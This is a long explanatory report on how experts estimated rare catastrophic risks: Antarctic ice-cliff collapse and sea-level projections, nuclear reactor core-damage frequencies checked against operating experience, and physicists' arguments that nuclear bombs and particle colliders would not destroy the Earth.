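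Larsen B, the standard example of a sudden collapse, took several weeks to break up. Minchew told MIT News that the cliff-failure scenario "is probably not going to play out", but warned that sea level could rise rapidly in plenty of other ways. The calculation does not settle the matter, because heavily cracked ice would fail at lower heights.

Jeremy Bassis, who had helped calculate the cliff strength used in the 2016 model, examined what happens after a cliff first collapses. In 2021, according to the University of Michigan, he and his colleagues became the first to combine the breaking and flow of ice in one model. They found that a glacier that has lost its ice shelf stretches and thins. If it thins faster than it breaks, the next cliff is lower than the last and the retreat can stop. Icebergs jammed in front of the cliff can also support it.

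DeConto, Pollard and a larger group published a revised projection the same year, using a model calibrated partly against observed ice loss. They projected about 35 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions and 9 metres by 2300, according to *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024). Their 2100 figure is a third of the higher 2016 average and within the range that Edwards's team had found without cliff collapse.

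| Antarctic contribution to sea level by 2100, high emissions | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DeConto and Pollard, 2016, higher Pliocene target | 105 cm | ±30 cm (one standard deviation) |
| DeConto and Pollard, 2016, lower Pliocene target | 64 cm | ±49 cm (one standard deviation) |
| Edwards and colleagues, 2019, with cliff collapse | 79 cm | 20–157 cm (90%) |
| Edwards and colleagues, 2019, without cliff collapse | 21 cm | 9–39 cm (90%) |
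| DeConto's revised model, 2021 | About 35 cm | |

All these figures came from one ice sheet model or an emulator of it. Morlighem's group used three other models to study Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, where the 2016 model had projected retreat far inland. They also replaced the rule for cliff collapse with one from a detailed simulation of flowing and breaking ice. Under the new rule, cliffs up to 135 metres high are stable. Cliffs just above that height retreat at about 1 metre a day, and the rate increases steeply with height, with no upper limit.

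In the first experiment they removed all the floating ice at once and ran the models for 100 years. The front of Thwaites hardly moved. Its motion depends on a simple difference:

speed at which the front advances = speed of the ice − rate at which the cliff breaks off

The exposed cliff was taller than 135 metres in only a few places, and there it broke off at no more than 6 to 7 metres a day, or about 2.5 kilometres a year. Without the shelf, the ice behind the cliff sped up by as much as 3 kilometres a year, so new ice generally reached the cliff at least as fast as ice broke off. The glacier also thinned by 100 to 150 metres a year near the front, which lowered the cliff.

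The second experiment addressed the fear that retreat inland would expose taller cliffs. The group forced the grounding line back by 1 kilometre a year for 50 years, into a basin more than 1,000 metres deep, and then removed the shelf. The cliff then exceeded 135 metres over long stretches, but the retreat still stopped within a few years because the glacier had thinned during the forced retreat. In further runs, the retreat became unstoppable only when the cliffs broke off 25 times faster.

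Morlighem and colleagues describe their assumptions as worst-case, and many are. They removed the shelf instantly, never let it regrow, and ignored the icebergs that might prop up the cliff. But the people who derived the cliff rule consider it conservative, since it probably makes cliffs too strong and their retreat too slow. The simulations also left out ordinary iceberg calving, so, like the Los Alamos fire simulation, they do not give a true upper bound. All three models used the same cliff rule, so their agreement does not test the rule.

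*The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited* (Sun and Gudmundsson, 2026) removed part of that doubt by applying the 2016 rule in a high-resolution model of the same region. The results were reliable only with a mesh finer than 2 kilometres, whereas the 2016 model had used a 10-kilometre grid. On fast-flowing glaciers with tall fronts, the cliffs began to retreat, but the ice soon deformed and lowered them, and the retreat reversed. The stability of Thwaites in the 2024 study was therefore not due only to that study's gentler rule.

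They also found that the 2016 rule conflicts with observation. In some slow-flowing parts of the coast, cliffs already stand more than 80 metres high. Under the rule they should be retreating, but they are not. This is stronger evidence against the rule than any simulation, though it doesn't exclude some other form of cliff collapse. Gudmundsson was also an author of the 2024 study, so the two tests are not fully independent.

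Morlighem's group stress that the older instability, in which the grounding line retreats into thicker ice, could still destroy Thwaites over several centuries. In October 2026, UC Irvine (2026) reported a model in which seawater reaches further beneath the glacier than earlier models allowed. In that model, Thwaites adds up to 3 centimetres to sea level by 2100 without further warming, twice the previous estimates. A second study, described in NDTV Profit's *The Doomsday Glacier Is Melting*, found that the glacier would keep losing ice for at least 150 years even if the ocean stopped melting it from below.

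### Scoring the experts

While the models disagreed, some researchers asked specialists for their own probabilities. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall had done this for the ice sheets in 2013, and some of the higher sea-level projections already relied on their results before the 2016 model appeared. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019).

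They used a method devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which starts by testing the experts on questions from their field whose answers the organisers know. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, the truth should fall outside the range between the low and high values about one time in ten. Such an expert would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of seeing it fall outside on 10 of 20 questions, so an expert with that result is badly overconfident.

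The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a cut-off. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. For example, an expert with an accuracy of 0.5 and an information score of 1 would have a weight of 0.5. That is five times the weight of a more precise but less accurate colleague with scores of 0.05 and 2, whose weight would be 0.1.

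The panel's median estimate was that Greenland and Antarctica together would raise sea level by 51 centimetres by 2100 in a world 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, with a 95th percentile of 178 centimetres. For 2°C of warming, the figures were 26 and 81 centimetres. Adding the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers brought the 95th percentile in the warmer case to more than 2 metres.

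The scores show which experts are overconfident about measurable quantities. It is less clear whether they show who is good at judging a collapse that has never happened, since no expert has had practice at that. The scores are also noisy because they are based on few questions, and small differences in accuracy can shift a lot of weight from one expert to another. Supporters of the method reply that panels weighted by score have usually done better than equally weighted ones on questions held back for checking. That is a good reason to prefer weights to a simple average, but the checks also use questions about measurable quantities.

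The experts had also read the same papers. They gave their answers in 2018, when the 2016 model was the most prominent new result and before Edwards's team had published its re-analysis or Clerc's team its calculation. Part of the long upper tail may therefore reflect the 2016 estimate, in which case the panel doesn't independently support that estimate. Scoring each expert separately can't correct an error that most of them share.

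### A case outside the likely range

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, estimated in its 2021 assessment that sea level would likely rise by a total of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. The range excluded cliff collapse because it covered only processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence.

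The IPCC still took the process into account. Drawing on both Bamber's panel and DeConto's 2021 model, it said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. It described how this might happen in a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", an account of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. According to Morlighem and colleagues, this storyline has twice as much sea-level rise by 2100 as the other projections, and more than 15 metres by 2300.

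This arrangement works well for making decisions. The owner of a beach car park can plan by the likely range, but the designer of a flood barrier meant to last a century needs to know what happens if the ice cliffs collapse. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a joint American and British research programme, took a similar view of the 2024 results. It said the most extreme predictions for this century had become less likely, but planners in low-lying areas should still consider unlikely, high-risk cases. Keeping ice-cliff collapse separate from the main range also made the assessment easier to correct, because the studies of 2024 and 2026 weaken the storyline without changing that range.

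On probability, the IPCC avoided a verdict. The figures from Edwards's team show what is missing. They found a 36% chance that Antarctica adds more than a metre by 2100 if cliffs collapse as in the 2016 model, and practically no chance otherwise. If p is the probability that cliffs do behave in this way, then under high emissions:

P(more than 1 metre from Antarctica) ≈ 0.36 × p

The result is 3.6% if p is 10% and 18% if p is 50%. A city might accept a 3.6% risk but build defences against an 18% risk. The IPCC gave no value for p, and neither did the modelling studies, which calculated what cliffs would do under a given rule. The IPCC's glossary applies "low-likelihood" to outcomes whose probability is low or not well known, but few readers would guess the second meaning. "Possible, likelihood unknown" would have been a more accurate label for cliff collapse in 2021.

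The IPCC's decision not to give a probability is defensible while the evidence is this thin, provided that some observation could make an estimate possible. The IPCC did not name one, but the Thwaites Glacier may supply it. Robert Larter of the British Antarctic Survey told Live Science (*'Poised to disintegrate'*, 2026) that the last of the ice shelf in front of the glacier was very likely to break up in 2026. Wherever this leaves a cliff between 100 and 135 metres high, the cliff would retreat at full speed under the 2016 rule but stay in place under the rule used by Morlighem's group. If it stayed in place, that would be further evidence against the 2016 rule, though it would not show what happens after a faster break-up or in the deeper basin inland. If the front instead retreated for years and exposed ever taller cliffs, the IPCC would have good reason to move the process into its main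 range.

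## Did operating experience bear out the reactor accident estimates?

Nuclear engineers have had more evidence to test their estimates against than glaciologists, who have not yet been able to test their rules on a tall ice cliff. In 1975 a US government study estimated how often the core of a power reactor would melt, before any commercial reactor of the type it covered had suffered such an accident. By the end of 2012 the world's power reactors had run for a combined 15,000 years or more, and several cores had melted. People who have tried to compare that record with the estimate disagree about which accidents to count and whether to pool such different reactors.

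Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats and may melt. Core damage means serious harm to the fuel, and the core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year of operation. It includes both accidents in which the containment building holds most of the radioactive material, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, and accidents in which the material escapes, as at Chernobyl in 1986.

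### Event trees, fault trees and shared causes

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts for a 1957 study and settled on an estimate of about one severe accident in a million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the regulator's historian, Wellock (2021), describes two attempts in the mid-1960s to calculate the figure instead. The first had so few operating records that it could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. The second combined judgement with failure data and put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both useless.

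A better method came partly from the American missile programme, for which Bell Labs had developed fault trees in 1962. A fault tree runs backwards from the failure of one safety system to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it. If any one of several faults would cause the failure on its own, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. If the failure requires all of the faults, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, and branches according to whether each safety function works, until every path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core.

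Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the operators have a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The fault tree gives the part in brackets, and the event tree gives the rest:

core damage frequency = 0.05 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year

That is one accident in 500,000 reactor-years, calculated from failures common enough for engineers to have counted them. But the multiplication in the brackets is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as dirty fuel from a shared tank. Then:

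P(both fail) = (0.05 × 0.02) + (0.95 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.0014

The result is more than three times the earlier figure, and the error grows as the plant adds backups. With a third generator, simple multiplication puts the probability that all of them fail at 0.000008, one-fiftieth of its figure for two. If the dirty fuel can disable all three, the true probability is about 0.001, which is more than a hundred times the calculated one and only a quarter lower than with two generators.

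Engineers knew of cases such as one in West Germany, where a manufacturing defect had disabled the relays meant to shut down a reactor. General Electric nevertheless put the chance that one of its reactors would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, called this "nonsense", and experts in three countries put the chance at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

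The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 is the clearest example. The physicist Suvrat Raju notes in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) that the plant had 13 backup diesel generators and that the tsunami disabled all but one. If each generator independently had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing twelve in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. But the same earthquake cut off the outside power and caused the tsunami, so the loss of outside power and the failure of the backups had a common cause.

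### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a serious accident was and how much harm it would do. Nearly 60 people worked on the project, which Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran day to day. They analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied their conclusions to the whole American industry. Their report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), appeared in October 1975, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had replaced the AEC as regulator.

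In May 1973, before doing much fault-tree analysis, Rasmussen had told the AEC to expect a core-melt frequency of about 1 in a million reactor-years. The draft of August 1974 put it at 1 in 17,000, and the final report put it at 1 in 20,000, fifty times the figure the AEC had hoped to confirm. The estimated chance of an accident had risen sharply, but the estimated death toll was much lower than in earlier studies. The team traced most of the risk to small pipe breaks, human error and shared causes of failure, whereas regulators had concentrated on a rupture of the largest pipe.

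The study's executive summary compared nuclear power with other dangers. Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations. The NRC repeated them in its press release, stating that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities and that someone living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

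These comparisons set counted deaths, such as those in air crashes, against model-based estimates for reactors. The study also cited as significant that reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record gave little support for a rate as low as 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, since even reactors that melted down once in 1,000 reactor-years on average would have about an 82% chance of running for 200 without a meltdown.

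### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to examine WASH-1400. They reported in September 1978 that they couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They gave three reasons: many of the failure rates rested on too little data, nobody could properly quantify shared causes of failure, and some of the statistical procedures were questionable.

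They also criticised the study's staff for answering some valid objections from outside reviewers evasively or not at all. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary did not summarise the report and had been written to persuade the public that reactors were safe. But his group said that fault trees combined with event trees were, given adequate data, the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities.

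The industry's reviewers agreed with much of this. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity companies, thought the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Lewis's group had been unwilling to say whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low, but EPRI judged that the estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low.

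The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and wrote that they did "not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk. Their staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who compared nuclear power with other risks had to show the wide uncertainty and mention how hard it is to have confidence in estimates of probabilities far too low for experience to confirm.

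The NRC had rejected the study's numbers but kept its method, though many people remembered the decision as a rejection of both. A later review committee wrote in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990) that the NRC had told its staff to avoid the study and its methods. In its statement, the NRC supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment", which is the general name for such analyses. But the statement's practical effect may have been closer to what the committee described. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff."

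### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater supply, which carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened and stuck open, cooling water escaped through it, and the operators misread what was happening. Much of the core melted. The presidential commission investigating the accident pointed out that WASH-1400 had ranked this type of accident as the most probable for a similar reactor.

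The accident supported the study's account of how reactors fail, but it was weaker evidence for the frequency. The NRC's own analysts later warned that a model isn't proved right just because the next accident follows the path it rated most likely. Still, even a single accident can help us choose between estimates that are far apart. If we take 500 reactor-years as a round figure for American experience by 1979, the chance of at least one meltdown was about 2.5% at WASH-1400's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It was 0.2% if that rate was 12 times too high, as EPRI had suggested, and 0.05% at the old figure of one in a million. The accident was fifty times as likely at WASH-1400's rate as at the old figure, though it would have been more likely still if the true rate was higher than WASH-1400's.

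### Turning near misses into a frequency

Lewis's group had recommended that the NRC analyse precursors, or near misses. The NRC set up a programme to do this at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the summer of 1979. Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency quickly, but lesser failures happen every year, and each shows how much protection was left.

For each precursor, analysts calculate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core, called the conditional probability of core damage. They enter the failures that occurred into an event tree and use ordinary failure rates for everything else. Suppose the plant in the earlier example loses its outside power and one generator fails to start. Core damage then requires the second generator to fail (0.02) and the operators not to restore power in time (0.1), so the conditional probability is 0.002. If the first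 generator might have failed because of dirty fuel from the shared tank, the chance that the second fails rises to about 0.07 and the conditional probability to 0.007.

If a safety system fails but nothing happens to call on it, the analysts estimate how likely an initiating event was while the system was out of order. A generator that has been broken for a month while the outside power stayed on gives (0.05/12) × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 8 in a million. An actual meltdown counts as 1. With p₁ to pₙ for the conditional probabilities of all the precursors in a period, and T for the number of reactor-years, the estimate is:

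core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

If a fleet ran for 100 reactor-years and its only events were the power failure, at 0.002, and the broken generator, at 0.000008, the estimate would be their sum divided by 100, which is about 0.00002 per reactor-year, or 1 in 50,000.

The method depends on full reporting. US law requires nuclear plants to report safety failures, and the NRC has inspectors at every site, so few events go unreported. Applying the method to AI incidents would require a comparable record. The first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. It examined 529 closely and classed 169 as precursors, 52 of which had a conditional probability of severe core damage of at least 1 in 1,000.

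Their estimate was between 0.0017 and 0.0045 core-damage accidents per reactor-year, or one in roughly 220 to 590 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's core-melt figure. About half of the estimate came from the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the rest came from the other 168 events combined. Two of those events stood out: the loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California, and a fire in a room full of control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

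Yet the failure rates of individual safety functions mostly agreed with WASH-1400's to within a factor of ten. Part of the gap in the total arose because WASH-1400 had left out some causes of accidents. It analyzed the Browns Ferry fire only cursorily, and its total frequency included no general estimate for fires, floods or earthquakes. More accurate failure rates for pumps and valves couldn't have reduced this structural uncertainty.

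The precursor estimate also had weaknesses, many of them acknowledged in the report. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre, wrote in the report's preface that the figure might be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high. He asked whether anyone could tell, from the one meltdown on record, if such accidents were due every 4 years or every 100. The sum can also count the same danger twice. In the example, a power failure adds to the total because the generators might also have failed, and a broken generator adds to it because the power might also have failed, although both lead to the same accident.

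Thomas Novak (1982) of the NRC's staff, in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, told a licensing appeal board that the result was not an NRC position and that modifications the NRC had already required should remove about 85% of the risk, leaving between 0.0003 and 0.0007 per reactor-year. The precursors of 1980 and 1981 gave an even lower figure, 0.00016, according to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. The number of precursors per year had hardly changed, but they were less serious. Some of the improvement was probably real, since plants had changed their equipment and procedures. But two years without a meltdown would have been likely at the old rate too, and leaving Three Mile Island out of the calculation halves that rate.

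### Later revisions and NUREG-1150

From 1984 the precursor reports listed events by severity instead of giving an average core damage frequency. Only three events from 1987 to 1997 had a conditional probability of core damage of 1 in 1,000 or more, compared with 52 in the first eleven years. Sattison warns against reading a trend into the reports. The first analysts used one standard set of event trees for each of the two main reactor designs. Later analysts divided the plants into classes, and from 1994 they had 75 plant-specific models. The rules for selecting events also changed. Some of the drop may therefore reflect better models of the plants' backup systems.

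The programme still runs. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event now generally counts as a precursor if the conditional probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability while equipment was broken, is at least one in a million. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while equipment is broken, analysts calculate both values and keep the higher one instead of adding them.

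The NRC also replaced WASH-1400 with a new study, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants and appeared in 1990 after two drafts and several outside reviews. By then the owner of one of the five, the Zion plant near Chicago, had promised changes to make some of the accidents identified in the drafts less likely, so the NRC's staff planned to account for those changes in the final version. When a risk estimate leads to changes at a plant, it becomes harder to check against later accidents, because it describes the plant as it was before the changes.

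The new study's uncertainty ranges were wide. In most detailed studies of that period, the high end of the range for core damage frequency was about ten times the low end or more. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) points out that even these ranges usually covered only parameter uncertainty. NUREG-1150 was open about one disagreement over models, giving separate results for two expert groups' estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur instead of blending them.

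### Eight meltdowns, or three?

By the end of 2012 the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. If accidents are rare, independent and equally likely in every reactor-year, the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution. With λ for the rate per reactor-year and T for the number of reactor-years, the chance of exactly n accidents is:

P(n) = e^(−λT) × (λT)ⁿ / n!

The NRC's goal is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is 1.5. Raju counts eight: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima, one for each reactor that melted down. The chance of eight or more when the expected number is 1.5 is about 1 in 6,000.

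Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because all three contributed to the total of reactor-years, and he calls it incorrect to count them once. He is right for an average rate per reactor. But the Poisson formula assumes independent events, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of generators that one wave can flood. Counting Fukushima once reduces the list to six. If the worldwide average were 1 in 10,000, the chance of six or more would be about 0.0045, or 1 in 220. This is still strong evidence against that average, but it is more than 25 times weaker than when the three reactors are counted separately.

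The answer also depends on how much damage counts as an accident. About 50 kilograms of fuel melted in the first Saint-Laurent accident, and it is debatable whether analysts' core damage frequencies are meant to cover accidents of that kind. If only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count, there have been three accidents, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least that many about one time in five. The table gives the chances for each way of counting.

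| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at WASH-1400's 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, with three at Fukushima | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima counted once | 6 | 0.0045 | 0.0001 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima counted once | 3 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

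Raju himself tested the core damage frequencies claimed by reactor manufacturers selling to India, which were between 1 and 7 in 10 million. He calculated the probability that the true rate was that low, given the accidents so far. For the French-designed EPR reactor, that probability was about 1 in 100 billion, even after he counted Fukushima as a single accident and allowed for safety to improve over time.

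That result is less decisive than it looks, because the manufacturers' figures were for new designs and the accidents happened in old ones. Raju allowed for this, but assumed that safety could have improved by a factor of 50 at most. The average over the whole record is about 1 in 2,000. A 50-fold improvement would bring that to 1 in 100,000, which is still about 15 times the EPR's figure, so the assumption nearly rules out the manufacturers' claim before the calculation begins. A 700-fold improvement may well be implausible, but an argument for that would have to be based on the engineering. A probability of 1 in 100 billion is also open to the same objection as a very low estimate of accident risk, because the chance that the model behind it is wrong is much higher than the probability it gives.

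Raju's stronger argument against the manufacturers is that they would not risk money on their own estimates. At the accident rate claimed for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, 1 in 10 million a year, full insurance up to the country's liability limit of about 25 billion rupees should have cost around 2,500 rupees a year. Suppliers nevertheless refused to sell reactors if they might be liable for an accident caused by faulty equipment. Fear of unlimited claims may partly explain this refusal, but the refusal is hard to reconcile with real confidence in the claimed rate.

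### The regulator's reply

After Fukushima, several researchers published estimates based on the worldwide accident record. These ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 reactor-years, partly because the researchers counted anything from three to eleven accidents. In a response for the NRC, Siu and colleagues argued that pooling all reactors means assuming that every plant had the same design and operated under the same conditions throughout. Plants differ in their cooling systems, their sites and their exposure to floods and earthquakes, and owners have repeatedly modified the plants after accidents and risk studies. Estimates for individual American plants range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 reactor-years.

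Pooling works well when the machines are alike. Raju mentions that Boeing expected the batteries of its new 787 airliner to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000. All the aircraft had the same kind of battery, so the NRC's objection to pooling would not apply.

The objection is sound for reactors, but the more narrowly analysts define a group of similar reactors, the less operating experience the group has. American light-water reactors, the type that WASH-1400 covered, had run for about 3,840 reactor-years with one core-damage accident. At WASH-1400's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident is about 17%, so the American record does not contradict the estimate. But at a rate ten times higher, the chance of no more than one accident is about 43%, so the record is also compatible with that rate.

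Reactors would have to run without an accident for a long time to show that their accident rate is low. If accidents happen at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of having none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year therefore takes about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, or three centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. For the rate claimed for the EPR, it would take more than 4 million reactor-years.

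Siu and colleagues put the average for American plants at about 1 in 20,000, the same as WASH-1400. They describe the match as largely a coincidence, since only the modern figure includes fires, floods and earthquakes. The average was about twice as high in the mid-1990s. They attribute the drop partly to changes at the plants and partly to changes in the models, so the lower figure is not a measurement of improved safety.

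The best evidence for the estimates concerns the component failure rates used in the models. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to count, and they are similar enough across plants for analysts to pool the data. NRC studies found that the failure rates in risk assessments generally agreed with these counts. Such checks cannot reveal a path to an accident that the models omit, though other work sometimes does. Around 1990, a French study showed that under some conditions core damage could be about as likely while a reactor was shut down or at low power as at full power. American analysts then added this possibility to their own studies.

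Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between the worldwide operating record and the models' estimates should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. For regulation, however, they rely on plant-specific estimates, and often on the change in core damage frequency that a proposed modification would cause. If the same model produces the figures before and after the modification, many of its errors cancel out. The NRC allowed this kind of relative comparison in January 1979. The comparison fails if the model leaves out the process that the modification affects. For example, in a model without fires, moving the cables of two backup systems into one room would appear to add no risk.

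## How did physicists argue that particle colliders are safe?

To judge whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth, physicists looked for places where nature had already made the same collisions. They could not wait for accidents to test their estimates, whereas nuclear engineers could compare theirs with thousands of reactor-years of operation and several core meltdowns. During an earlier scare over the first nuclear weapons, physicists had no such natural comparison and had to rely on calculation alone.

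### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, later a critic of the nuclear winter estimates, answered the question in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated 1946, the year after the first bomb test.

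They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Even when they used deliberately high guesses for how readily nitrogen fuses, the loss was larger at every temperature. But the ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. It fell to about 1.6 at a temperature that only bombs far larger than those then planned could have produced.

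Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers the argument convincing but notes that the three physicists left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They also called for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The report gave no probability of disaster. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the report that could yield such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

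### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles, many of them atomic nuclei, that constantly strike stars, moons and one another. Some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to test the fear that a violent enough collision could tip empty space into a lower energy state. Physicists think such a state may exist. The change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

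Hut and Rees argued that if collisions of a given kind could do this, cosmic rays would already have done it. If all such collisions carry the same risk, and none of the natural ones has caused a disaster, then roughly:

P(disaster at the collider) < (collisions in the collider) / (collisions in nature)

Physicists estimated that about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions between heavy nuclei could have affected us by now. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, was expected to make about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the upper limit on the chance that those collisions would cause a catastrophe is about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The limit rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶ if only collisions between gold nuclei count, because RHIC uses gold and cosmic rays contain much less gold than iron.

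Kent points out that limits obtained this way are weaker than they look. If the risk were exactly at the limit, natural collisions would have caused one disaster on average, but there would still be a 37% chance that they had caused none. A limit with 95% confidence is about three times higher, which hardly matters when the limit is as low as 10⁻²⁶. The argument depends much more on assuming that the natural collisions match the artificial ones in every way that matters, and that we would know if one had caused a disaster.

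### Strangelets and the Moon

RHIC raised a different fear in 1999. When a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether the collider might create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this but mentioned strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an odd atom, but a negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process until it had consumed the planet.

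Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the collider's dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do harm, the stable form must have negative charge, and a heavy-ion collision must be able to make it. The physicists considered each condition unlikely. They thought the last was especially unlikely because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot.

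They also made a rough calculation for a strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons, with 22 strange quarks. In experiments at lower energy, each extra proton or neutron in a clump had made it about 50 times rarer, and they estimated that each strange quark would make it another 5 times rarer. Starting from a clump of two, which nearly every collision produces, the chance is:

0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision

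Over RHIC's planned lifetime, that comes to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The calculation extends a rule for ordinary nuclei far beyond the data, so the exact value is unreliable, but the rule could be wrong by many powers of ten and the danger would still be negligible.

The committee's evidence from nature was weaker. The Moon has no atmosphere to block cosmic rays, and its surface contains plenty of iron. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck that iron about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without turning the Moon into strange matter. If these collisions are equivalent to RHIC's, the chance of a catastrophe over the ten years is at most 2 in 100 billion. But the Moon provides no useful limit if only collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's energy count.

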